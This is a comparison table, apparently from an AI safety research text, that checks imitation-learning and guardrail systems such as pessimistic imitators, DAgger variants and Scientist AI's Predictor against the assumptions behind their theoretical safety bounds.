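| System | Truth on the list | Exact posterior | α below w(truth) | Demonstrator on call | Indifferent environment | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
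| Pessimistic imitator, travel-agent simulation | Yes, by design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All five theorems, too loose to be useful |
| Context tree weighting | Only for tree-like demonstrators | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Regret against the best tree |
| Exploding-bandit guardrail | Yes, by design | Yes | Only if α < 1/1,024 | Not needed | Not needed | Harm bound |
| EnsembleDAgger and CubeDAgger | Not ensured | No | No posterior weights | During training | Doubtful in fast tasks | None of the ideal imitator's |
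| AIM | Not ensured | No, a learned score | No posterior weights | During training | Plausible in simulation | None of the ideal imitator's |
| Base language model | Unknown | Approximate at best | No top set | No | No | None of the ideal imitator's |
| Scientist AI's Predictor | Assumed | Only in the limit of computation | Not needed | Not needed | Models the effects of its own answers | C × R, with both argued to be small |
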